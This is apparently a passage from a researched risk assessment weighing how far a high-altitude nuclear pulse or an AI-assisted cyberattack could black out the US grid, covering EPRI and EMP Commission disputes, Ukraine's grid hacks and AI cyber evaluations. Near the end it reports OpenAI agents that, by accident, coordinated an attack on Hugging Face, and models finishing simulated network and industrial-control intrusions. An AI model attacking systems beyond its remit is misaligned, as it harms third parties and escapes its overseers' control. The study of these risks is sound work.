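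Buildings weaken the field. Vermeer cites an estimate that a windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, to 5,000 volts per metre, so the same conductor inside would pick up 50 volts. Brick and concrete give less protection. The table compares this benchmark with Starfish's peak in Honolulu, about 5,600 volts per metre.

| Field and location | 1 cm conductor | 10 cm conductor |
|---|---|---|
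| Benchmark peak, outdoors | 500 volts | 5,000 volts |
| Benchmark peak, inside the metal building | 50 volts | 500 volts |
| Starfish in Honolulu, outdoors | 56 volts | 560 volts |
| Starfish in Honolulu, inside the metal building | 5.6 volts | 56 volts |

Fifty volts may still be too much for some chips, but many devices have built-in protection against static electricity, which can produce brief shocks of thousands of volts. Survival also depends on the device's design and whether it is switched on.

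A metal building protects its contents much less if cables run into it from outside. A power or telephone cable can pick up the pulse outdoors and carry it through the wall. Surge protectors where cables enter reduce this danger, and fibre-optic cables without metal parts avoid it, because glass does not conduct electricity.

The simple formula fails badly for long wires. The Honolulu circuit that Vittitoe studied was a loop 914 metres long, so multiplying its length by the field would give about five million volts, but he estimated 950 volts at the fuse. The two sides of the loop ran close together and picked up nearly the same voltage, so they mostly cancelled each other out. The pulse's reflection from the ground cancelled much of the rest within about ten billionths of a second. Very high voltage figures for long power lines need the same scrutiny.

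### Why 1962 is a poor guide to modern grids

The 1962 tests could make the danger look smaller than it is. The field in Honolulu was only about a ninth of the benchmark peak. According to later calculations, the same bomb would have produced a field four to five times as strong over the northern United States, where the Earth's magnetic field is stronger. Hawaii's equipment was also sturdy, with vacuum tubes in its electronics and bulky mechanical relays in its grid, whereas modern grids depend on computers. The Space Review, an online magazine, estimates that modern chips are about a million times more sensitive to E1 than the electronics of the early 1960s. But that estimate compares bare components, and a chip inside a shielded cabinet with surge protection is much less vulnerable.

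The tests could also make the danger look larger than it is. Honolulu's streetlights were part of an ageing system that the city was already replacing, and they failed at a part designed to short out when the voltage rose. Savage and colleagues describe the equipment in Kazakhstan as very antiquated. Telephone companies have since replaced many long copper lines, the kind that failed in Kazakhstan, with optical fibre. Engineers have also spent decades improving protection against lightning and electrical interference, and some of it helps against a nuclear pulse too.

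Savage and colleagues think E1 would probably cause more trouble now than in 1962, but they dismiss the idea that every electronic device in a country would fail, and doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop. They work for Metatech, a firm that specialises in electromagnetic threats, so they have no obvious reason to play down the danger.

Engineers still learn from simulators that expose individual devices to artificial pulses. A simulator can show whether a relay survives, but not what happens when a pulse hits thousands of relays, computers and transformers across a continent at once. Some of the best data are also secret, because they could reveal the design of nuclear weapons or the weaknesses of military equipment. Predictions of how long a country would be without power therefore come mainly from models.

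### Small devices and nuclear weapons

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory notes that purpose-built non-nuclear weapons can also generate E1-type pulses. Savage and colleagues warn that criminals or terrorists could use such devices against the electronics in a building or substation.

These non-nuclear devices have a short reach because their signal weakens as it spreads out. In the simplest case, a device that produces 10,000 volts per metre at a distance of 10 metres produces 1,000 at 100 metres and only 10 at 10 km. A high-altitude nuclear explosion avoids this limit because it turns a huge area of the upper atmosphere into the source of the pulse. Non-nuclear devices also produce no E3, since they cannot distort the Earth's magnetic field. An attacker could damage one important site with such a device, but would need many devices in many places to black out a country. Vermeer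 left high-powered microwaves out of his study because he judged that they would be difficult to use on a global scale.

A pulse over a whole country therefore requires a nuclear weapon and a missile or rocket that can carry it high above the atmosphere. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, the United States, Russia and China could certainly produce such a pulse, and some of the others probably could. Hawaiian officials have worried about North Korea in particular since it began testing long-range missiles.

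A terrorist group would have to obtain a state's nuclear weapon, a suitable rocket and people able to operate both. This would be far harder than the biological work at which Aum Shinrikyo failed. There is also no equivalent of the lone scientist whom the FBI blames for the anthrax letters, because no single person has access to both a warhead and a rocket through their job. AI is therefore much less likely to enable new attackers to carry out an EMP attack than a biological one.

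The states that could carry out a high-altitude nuclear attack have strong reasons not to. Vermeer warns that other nuclear powers would see it as the start of a nuclear war and might respond with their own weapons. A government that accepted that risk would probably be using the pulse to open a larger nuclear attack, in which bombs exploding over cities and military bases would cause many of the deaths.

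## Whether one pulse could black out a country for a year

Warnings about electromagnetic pulses often include the claim that nine in ten Americans would die within a year of an attack. The figure comes from a novel and entered the record of Congress on 10 July 2008, when William Graham answered questions about it. Graham chaired the EMP Commission, which Congress had set up in 2001 to assess the danger of a pulse attack on the United States.

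### What William Graham was asked

In the hearing transcript *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (House Armed Services Committee, 2009), Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel in which a nuclear explosion high above the country shuts down its infrastructure and 90% of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked whether this was a realistic assessment of what "a really robust EMP laydown" could do. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

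Graham explained that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, most of whom do not produce their own food. He thought ten percent of the population, or 30 million people, was probably about as many as could survive in a basically rural economy.

He cites no model of hunger or disease in his answer. He assumes that, without electricity, the country could support no more people than it once had. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but farmland did not limit it to that number, and the population doubled by 1890 with hardly any electric power. Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, compared a long blackout to life in the 1880s, in remarks quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. The population was at least 50 million by then, so the same reasoning would leave at least a sixth of Americans alive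 instead of a tenth. The comparison could also be too optimistic, because people in the nineteenth century had horses, hand tools and farming skills that a modern city lacks.

Later versions of the claim usually don't mention the novel. Utility Dive, a trade publication, quotes the commission's 2017 testimony that a North Korean pulse attack could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. Wood said the commission estimated tens of millions of deaths, perhaps many more, if the power stayed off for over a year. A recent CSIS paper quotes an even vaguer passage from the commission's 2008 report, which says that many people may ultimately die.

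For the claim to be true, five things would have to happen: the pulse is strong over the whole country, it destroys equipment instead of merely tripping it, utilities can't replace large transformers in time, other countries fail to help, and most people then die. Nobody knows the real chances, but if each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen about one time in 32.

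### How strong the pulse would be across the country

Bartlett assumed an extreme weapon in his questions. Two senior Russian generals had told the commission that Russia had developed a "super-EMP" weapon with a peak field of 200,000 volts per metre, four times the usual benchmark. Graham agreed that such a weapon would still produce 50,000 to 100,000 volts per metre over much of the edge of the country. The public evidence for this weapon is the generals' claim and some Russian writing that used the same figure.

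An ordinary nuclear weapon would affect a large area much less evenly. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* describes an example in which one explosion exposes about 3 million square miles, roughly the area of the United States without Alaska and Hawaii. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, a 2025 paper by two US Army officers, points out a trade-off between the area a pulse covers and its strength. A single explosion therefore cannot produce the worst possible field everywhere.

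Much of the grid might still fail, because a failure in one region can spread to others that the pulse barely touched.

### Equipment that trips and equipment that breaks

A grid can lose power without much damage. Graham cited the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which began when a power line sagged into a tree. Protective equipment disconnected other lines as they overloaded. Nothing in the power system was damaged, and engineers restored the supply within two days.

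The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was similar. The voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and power stations disconnected automatically to prevent damage to their equipment. Each disconnection made the problem worse, and within seconds the supply failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, where more than 50 million people live. Engineers restarted the system with hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco, and nearly all customers had power again by the next morning.

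These cases, like Quebec's in 1989, show that the size of a blackout is a poor guide to how long it will last. Spanish engineers did not have to deal with thousands of broken controllers, but a pulse could be worse because its fast part, E1, might damage protective equipment and control computers. Graham argued that transformers and large switches would then be unprotected, and that operators who did not understand what had happened might cause further damage while trying to restore power.

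The extent of the damage is hard to predict. Bartlett described a country whose substations had lost their control units, whose large transformers were destroyed and where most cars no longer worked. Graham said the commission's test data supported this description, but also that the commission had lacked the money and staff for comprehensive tests. Bartlett's description of the cars conflicts with the later view of Savage and colleagues, whose firm tested equipment for the commission.

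CSIS expects the damage to be patchy. One device might fail while an identical one a few metres away survived because it faced a different direction. If three people stood together with different phones, one phone might be unaffected, another might need a restart, and the third might be permanently damaged. Even the working phones might have no signal if the nearest mast had failed. Crews could use the surviving parts for repairs, but they would first have to find out which parts still worked.

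### What EPRI tested

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for electricity companies, reached a much less alarming conclusion in a three-year study (EPRI, 2019). The study had funding and support from more than 60 American utilities and covered the transmission system, which carries electricity over long distances at high voltage.

For E1, the researchers calculated the voltages that a pulse would produce in a substation's cables, then tested when digital protective relays failed. These relays are small computers that detect a fault and disconnect the affected line. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) reports that relays withstood direct exposure to the field better than expected. But the cables picked up higher voltages than expected, and the relays failed at lower voltages than expected.

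EPRI estimated that a pulse with a peak field of 25,000 volts per metre would damage or disrupt a relay at about 5% of the points where transmission lines end. At the benchmark of 50,000 volts per metre, the share would be about 15%.

EPRI (2017) had already found that E3, the slow part of the pulse, would put only a limited number of large transformers at risk of heat damage from a single pulse, because it ends before most transformers can get hot enough. EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (2017) then simulated the grid for the first 112 seconds after an explosion, with a separate run for each of 11 target locations.

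All 11 runs showed large losses of power generation and demand. In five of them, the calculation broke down, which EPRI treats as a sign of voltage collapse, a drop in voltage severe enough to black out a whole area. Each collapse would probably cover several states or more, but none would cover the whole country. In two of the other six runs, there were signs of a possible collapse in an area no larger than a state. The simulation did not include damage from E1.

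In its 2019 study, EPRI combined the two parts of the pulse and again found that a regional blackout was possible but a national one was not. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, provided utilities had installed protection against E1, a condition that headlines tended to leave out. The study therefore does not show that an unprotected grid would recover quickly.

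Randy Horton, who led EPRI's research, told Utility Dive that some reports predicted a blackout of many months and the deaths of nine out of ten Americans, but that the research "didn't show that." EPRI studied substations and power lines, not food, water or medicine, so its findings help estimate how long a blackout would last but not how many people would survive a long one.

### The objections to EPRI's study

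The most detailed criticism is the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report on High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (2019). The task force, which includes more than 360 people from the military, government, universities and industry, wants policymakers to rely on the EMP Commission's reports instead of EPRI's. OTH Journal published the same critique as *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019).

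| | EMP Commission and its supporters | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the fast pulse, volts per metre | 50,000 as a standard; 200,000 for the reported Russian weapon | 25,000 and 50,000 |
| Peak of the slow pulse, volts per kilometre | 85 | 35 |
| Voltage at which relays begin to fail | About a third of EPRI's figure | About three times the commission's figure |
| Large transformers | Widespread destruction possible | Few at risk |
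| Blackout | Could be national and last many months | Regional |

The task force's best objection is that a pulse would hit far more than the transmission system. EPRI did not study power stations, the local distribution networks that bring electricity to homes, or the communications that operators depend on. EPRI accepts this. Horton said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that he did not want people to conclude that "EPRI has solved the HEMP problem." In a later paper, EPRI reported preliminary evidence that E1 could cause wide-scale damage or disruption in distribution systems, the kind of harm the critics had accused it of overlooking.

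The two sides also disagree about the strength of E3. The commission derived its figure of 85 volts per kilometre from Soviet test data, while EPRI took its figure of 35 from a model built at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The current in a given power line is proportional to the field, so the commission's figure would mean about 2.4 times as much current. The grid might then collapse in more regions, and more transformers might overheat. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because much of the relevant research is secret. In *EMP Task Force* (2019), NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, asks the government to share more of this research with the industry.

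The critics' objection to EPRI's E1 field is weaker. They say the peak field in its main scenario was far below the worst case, but EPRI repeated the assessment at the international benchmark. They have a better point about the relays. Tests for the commission in 2003 found that relays began to fail at a much lower voltage than in EPRI's tests. Newer relays may be tougher, or the two teams may have tested different types, but others can't tell which because EPRI did not name the models it tested.

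The task force also thinks EPRI underestimated how far failures would spread. In EPRI's simulation, the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves roughly the eastern half of the country, lost 27,870 megawatts of demand, about 40% of the loss in the 2003 blackout. Yet the 2003 blackout began with a few faults, while a pulse could disable relays at thousands of places at once. This is a good reason to expect a larger blackout than EPRI did, but not by itself a reason to expect a year-long one, since the 2003 blackout spread widely and still ended within days.

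Finally, the critics point out that utilities, which would have to pay for new protection, funded the study. That is a reason to check EPRI's assumptions, but it does not show they are wrong. The critics have interests too, since some have spent their careers on pulse defence. EPRI also published results that utilities might not have welcomed, including that relays are vulnerable to surges in their cables.

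Official assessments also differ. FERC's *Electromagnetic Pulse*, a summary bearing the federal energy regulator's name, warns that outages could affect major parts of the grid, possibly for months or longer, but it does not claim that the whole country would lose power. On the public evidence, a blackout of several states or more is quite plausible, and repairs could take much longer in some places than in others. A year-long nationwide blackout would require much more destruction than anyone has demonstrated, though EPRI's study is too narrow to rule it out.

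### How long a new transformer takes

People speak of a blackout lasting a year mainly because large power transformers are slow to replace. They weigh up to several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one for a particular site. Bartlett said in 2008 that replacements would have to come from abroad and would take about a year and a half.

The wait has since grown. In the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average delivery times at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks (about two years and nine months) for the units that connect power stations to the grid. The United States makes some of its large transformers but imports most of them.

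These figures are for normal orders, and much of the wait is time in a queue. After a national disaster, manufacturers could send the United States nearly finished units meant for other customers, if those customers and their governments agreed. Utilities could also use spares, move transformers from less important sites, and ration electricity so that the surviving transformers could serve more people. A grid that supplied a third of normal demand could run water pumps, hospitals and food stores while most factories stayed shut.

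The number of destroyed transformers therefore matters more than the delivery time for one. If a country could obtain ten replacements a month in an emergency, it would need about a month to replace ten transformers but two and a half years to replace 300. Long delivery times would cause local hardship if EPRI is right that few transformers would fail, but they could make the blackout last for years in some places if the commission's supporters are right about widespread damage.

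Smaller parts could also delay recovery. The task force notes that EPRI did not examine how many spare relays utilities keep, who would program them, or how crews would reach substations if fuel was short. Relays are much easier to ship than transformers, but if thousands failed at once, utilities could run out of spares and of people trained to install them.

### The cost of protecting the grid

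Engineers can reduce the damage from E1. The usual measures are surge protectors, optical fibre and metal shielding, and EPRI also lists shielded cables, filters and better grounding. In EPRI's measurements, a building enclosed in metal on all six sides protected the relays adequately. To protect against E3, utilities can install devices that block or reduce slow currents. These devices would also help in a solar storm, so they are easier to justify than protection useful only in a nuclear attack.

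The cost is much less clear. Graham told Congress that it would be "modest by any standard", partly because utilities replace many small control devices every few years and could buy protected replacements. EPRI Journal (2017) reported that a grid control room costs tens of millions of dollars and that protecting it against a pulse adds significantly to that. NERC described the costs as high. These statements can all be true, because adding protection to new equipment is usually cheaper than rebuilding old sites, and protecting a few essential sites costs far less than protecting everything.

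The national cost depends on how much of the grid has to keep working, and NERC's first policy recommendation was to decide this. Protecting every substation would cost a huge amount. Graham instead proposed letting the grid fail in a way that left the hardest parts to replace intact, so that engineers could restart it before people ran out of what they needed.

The other problem is who pays for protection. George Baker, an engineer who worked for the EMP Commission, told a Senate committee in 2019 that transmission companies could recover the cost under federal rules but owners of power stations could not. According to Power Magazine, companies also worried that later regulations might make early investments obsolete. A company that protects its power station bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to customers and to other companies on the same grid. Without a requirement or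 a subsidy, companies will probably install too little protection, even if more would be worth the money for the country.

That money could also go toward protection against more common threats. An assistant secretary at the US Department of Energy said in 2019 that he ranked pulses behind physical attacks and cyberattacks on the grid.

### Would most people die?

The longest large blackout in recent American history followed Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017. Some customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first six months, about 0.1% of the island's population. The estimate includes deaths from the storm itself and from the loss of power, water and medical care that followed.

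The nine-in-ten claim implies a death rate about a thousand times higher than Puerto Rico's. Puerto Rico is only a partial guide, because the mainland sent fuel, food, generators and repair crews, and power returned to many places long before the last repairs. A national blackout would leave fewer undamaged places to send help. But Puerto Rico shows that most of a population can survive many months without normal electricity if supplies still arrive.

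Cities would run short of food quickly. Graham accepted an estimate that the average city has about three days' supply, though the country as a whole has much more. A person can stay alive for some time on about 0.6 kg of dry grain a day, so 340 million people would need about 75 million tonnes a year. American farmers normally harvest more than 400 million tonnes of grain a year, much of which becomes animal feed or fuel. The immediate problem would be moving grain to people and giving them clean water and a way to cook while most fuel pumps had no power.

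*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, by the engineer David Denkenberger and his colleagues, examines a more extreme case, the loss of industry worldwide. It models how much less food farms would produce and looks for ways to compensate. People could eat crops that would otherwise go to animals or biofuel, waste less food, and plant more legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil without factory-made fertiliser. Burning wood from landfills could supply energy and some of the other nutrients that crops need. The study finds that these measures could feed everyone, and that adding other sources, such as fishing with wind-powered ships, could produce several times as much food as people need.

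A companion study, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), similarly concludes that nearly everyone's water, sanitation, shelter, health and transport needs could be met in the short and medium term.

These studies describe what is technically possible, not what would happen. People would need to know the methods, have the tools, and cooperate while hungry and frightened. Planting more legumes would not help someone who runs out of insulin or drinks contaminated water in the first month. The studies are still strong evidence against Graham's reasoning, because they show that the population of the 1860s is not a physical limit on how many could survive.

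Help from abroad makes a year of mass starvation even less likely. A single pulse over the United States might also affect parts of Canada and Mexico, but Europe, South America and most of Asia would still have power, factories and ships, and could send grain, medicine, generators and engineers. In a nuclear war, those regions might be under attack themselves and unable to help, but the pulse would then be only one of several causes of death.

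If most of the steps failed badly, deaths could run into the millions, especially among people who depend on medicines, medical equipment or piped water in large cities. Even if nine in ten Americans died, as claimed, the toll would be about 300 million, or just under 4% of humanity. That is above the threshold for RAND's biosecurity strategy, but below the 10% that the forecasting tournament counted as a catastrophe. The EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2018) describes an "existential threat" from warfare that includes such attacks, but the threat is to the United States, not to the human species.

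### Why a state might or might not try it

A pulse has some attractions for a weaker state. It would hurt the United States more than most of its possible enemies, because the United States depends more on electronics. The explosion would also kill almost nobody directly. CSIS argues that a government might therefore consider a pulse less provocative than a nuclear attack on a city, and less likely to lead to a wider war. A state fighting far from America might use a pulse to disrupt American support for the other side.

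Some governments have at least talked about such an attack. In 2017 North Korea's state news agency claimed that the country's new bomb could be used for a "super-powerful EMP" attack. Bartlett told the 2008 hearing that, at a meeting during the Kosovo war, the senior Russian politician Vladimir Lukin said that if Russia really wanted to hurt the United States "with no fear of retaliation", it could shut down the country's electricity and communications for six months or so. Lukin was boasting during an angry negotiation, and his condition that Russia would have no fear of retaliation is more revealing than his estimate of the damage.

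Russia would have good reason to fear retaliation. American early-warning satellites watch for missile launches, so the attacker would usually be easy to identify. The United States also designed its land-based missiles and nuclear communications to survive fields of about 50,000 volts per metre, with some margin. Graham said there were no data on how they would perform in the much stronger field that the Russian generals had described. But missile submarines patrolling distant oceans would be outside the affected area, so a pulse over America could not destroy the country's ability to retaliate.

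The victim would also have to respond before it knew how serious the damage was. American leaders might see a nuclear explosion overhead, lose contact with parts of the country and have only minutes to judge whether more missiles were coming. They might not treat it as a limited attack, even if the attacker intended one. Under the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might consider a nuclear response even to a major non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure. A nuclear explosion that blacked out several states would be a much clearer reason for one, though a president might still choose conventional weapons if few people had died.

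Uncertainty about the damage should also deter a careful attacker. In EPRI's simulations, the result depended on the target, and some runs showed no regional collapse. An attacker could use a nuclear weapon, cause a blackout that ended within days, and still face retaliation from a heavily armed United States.

Graham's main concern was attackers who might be less careful, such as an isolated regime or a state-backed terrorist group. He warned that a sponsor might try to hide its identity and that leaving the grid unprotected could invite an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* leaves open whether America's vulnerability encourages other countries to seek nuclear weapons. Retaliation is a weak deterrent to leaders who expect to lose power or die anyway. Such leaders could instead use the same weapon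 on a city, where they could be much surer of the result.

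## AI-assisted cyberattacks on the power grid

AI is more likely to contribute to a large blackout through hacking than through an electromagnetic pulse. Computers control much of the grid, and breaking into them is mostly software work, which language models do well. They cannot supply the nuclear warhead and rocket needed to produce a pulse that covers a whole country.

Someone could in principle use AI to take over a state's nuclear missile, but none of the AI risk studies cited here argues that a model would give anyone a wide-area electromagnetic pulse weapon. A model might help an engineer with a non-nuclear device, but such a device would threaten only one site.

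Warnings about hacking are much more common. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that AI could let rogue actors attack power and water systems more easily, more quickly and on a larger scale.

### A week without power for 100 million people

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines an attack that causes $100 billion of economic damage. It estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week:

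100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days

$100 billion ÷ 700 million person-days ≈ $143 per person per day

The American economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so the estimate implies losing more than half of normal output in the affected area. That seems plausible. People could catch up on some of the lost work later, which would lower the cost, but spoiled food and broken equipment would raise it. Later days without power probably also cost more than earlier ones, because backup fuel and food run out.

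In 2015, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, described a hypothetical attack of similar size that cuts power to 93 million people across 15 states, including those in New York City and Washington. Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's gave the event a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200, which is about a 5% chance over ten years if 1 in 200 is read as a yearly chance. But insurers commonly use one-in-200-year losses to decide how much money to hold in reserve, so the figure is closer to a planning standard than a forecast.

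### What hackers did to Ukraine's grid

GovAI describes its scenario as about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. In the best-known attack, on 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Several people carried out the attacks, which hit all three companies within 30 minutes of one another. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from an American research programme on industrial security, counts more than 50 affected substations. The American investigators relied on interviews and could not review the technical evidence, though many separate accounts agreed.

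The hackers began studying the Ukrainian companies' systems about six months before the attack, according to *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. Staff restored power within hours by operating the grid manually, but the companies worked under constraints for a long time afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports that the outage lasted up to six hours in some areas.

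Hackers struck again in December 2016 and cut power to part of Kyiv. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* describes the consequences as similar to those of the 2015 attack, but this blackout lasted only about an hour. The table compares both attacks with GovAI's scenario and with the accidental blackout in Spain and Portugal. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the 2016 attack affected as many customers as the 2015 one, and that people in Spain and Portugal were without power for half a day on average.

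| Blackout | Affected | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015, cyberattack | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | At most 56,000 customer-days |
| Ukraine 2016, cyberattack | 225,000 customers | 1 hour | 9,400 customer-days |
| Spain and Portugal 2025, accident | 50 million people | Half a day | 25 million person-days |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million people | 1 week | 700 million person-days |

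GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times as large as the 2015 attack if each customer is counted as one person. A customer is often a whole household, and at 2.5 people per customer the ratio would be about 5,000. The claim of four orders of magnitude is roughly right either way.

The gap is much smaller for accidents. The Iberian blackout was about 28 times smaller than GovAI's scenario and affected half as many people. Grids can therefore fail on nearly the scale GovAI imagines, but engineers normally restart them within a day or so. To cause $100 billion of damage, an attacker would have to keep the power off while thousands of people tried to restore it.

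More recent attacks have not caused large blackouts. In December 2025 hackers struck several sites on Poland's grid at once without causing a blackout. Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid* reports that the security firm Dragos attributed the attack to a Russian state group with medium confidence. In July 2026 suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days. A government source quoted in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the US grid had not suffered a large-scale breach by March 2026.

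Missiles have done far more harm to Ukraine's electricity supply than hacking has. The International Energy Agency reports that Russian missile and drone strikes and a harsh winter left some areas without power for 17 hours or more a day in early 2026. In mid-January the country needed 18 gigawatts but could supply only about 11. Russia had a decade of practice hacking the same grid, but evidently did not find hacking an adequate substitute for explosives.

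### Coordination as the main constraint

GovAI considered two ways of causing $100 billion of damage. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or trigger and sustain a cascading blackout. The study found no single narrow technical bottleneck. The main constraint appears to be operational capacity, meaning the ability to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

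An invented example shows why the number of targets matters. Suppose an attack has to succeed at 50 targets, with an independent 90% chance at each. The chance that it succeeds at all 50 is about 0.5%. A group that prepared for 60 targets and needed any 50 of them would have about a 97% chance, but it would also have ten more opportunities to be caught. If each target had a 5% chance of noticing the intruders in advance, the chance that none of the 60 noticed would be about 5%. One discovery might not stop the attack, but it could prompt a warning to every other company.

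Hackers can already attack many small, poorly defended targets at once. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) mentions a coordinated attack on more than 30 American water utilities in the same month. Some places had flooding or low water pressure. In October, hackers tampered with refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and reportedly starting fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that nobody has confirmed that AI played a part, and that hackers who can take over one type of commercial controller could not necessarily take over a grid. Electricity companies differ in their equipment and defences, and their staff are used to handling sudden failures.

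Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expects a major cyberattack to hit a few specific targets or one industry. He says in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that it "makes no sense to burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything".

Government hackers have the most operational capacity. Tech for Humanity Lab (2026), a research group at Virginia Tech, found that Russian state hackers run sustained and sophisticated campaigns against industrial systems, while pro-Russian groups outside the state are opportunistic and have limited technical ability. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* likewise assigns grid sabotage to leading state-level institutions, even in its smaller case, an attack on a regional company with about 500,000 customers, roughly twice as many as lost power in Ukraine in 2015.

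### How far AI agents ease the constraint

AI agents could in principle supply some of this capacity, because a group can run many copies of a model at once. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of the security firm Frenos, points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) that AI does not eat, sleep or run out of patience. This could help in a campaign that needs months of quiet preparation.

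The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems working alone "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since weakened that judgement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take human experts around 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

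Results had improved a month later, when Mythos Preview finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This result is the most relevant to blackouts because industrial control systems run power stations and substations.

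These simulations start after the attacker has gained access to the network, which is itself an obstacle, and each involves only one network. Completing Cooling Tower shows that a model can take control of one simulated system, but not that it could prepare the same attack at 100 companies undetected or stop engineers from restoring power by hand. The success rates are also imprecise because they are based on only ten attempts.

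It is risky to rely on these limits for long because models are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. AISI's estimate three months earlier had been eight months, or less than threefold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. For a rough comparison with Ukraine, six months of full-time work by one person is about 1,000 hours, or 50 times as long as The Last Ones. At one doubling every 4.7 months, task length would grow 50-fold in a little over two years. However, the hackers in Ukraine worked as a team, and part of the difficulty was staying hidden, which task length may not capture.

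Frenos tested whether ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems, including those for power and water. Three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%, and the best openly downloadable model succeeded in 36%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores came from a lack of skill or from refusals.

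The 90% figure is less alarming than it looks, because Frenos gave the models information about the targets. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos says the study did not show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. Frenos also sells security to the companies it is warning. But Thomas said the researchers used a fairly simple setup and a better one might have raised the scores.

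A January 2026 attack on a Mexican water utility fits the more cautious reading. Claude helped the hackers identify monitoring systems, but they failed to break into the operational controls.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* discusses the strongest evidence on how AI agents coordinate attacks, an accident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Large numbers of agents can therefore divide up an attack without people directing each one. But they attacked a single internet company, which detected and disclosed the attack within days. An attack on a grid would require similar coordination across many separate companies, and much better secrecy.

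On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 version of the company's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a broad goal. The lower level, High, covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, which is closer to the constraint GovAI identified. The Critical rating is a strong sign that technical skill is becoming easier to get, but it does not measure the chance of a blackout. OpenAI restricts the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

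Sceptics point out that earlier warnings did not come true. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites their argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet the release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. This is good evidence that such a model does not cause immediate disaster, but a few months without one is much weaker evidence against the risk of a rare attack that might take half a year to prepare.

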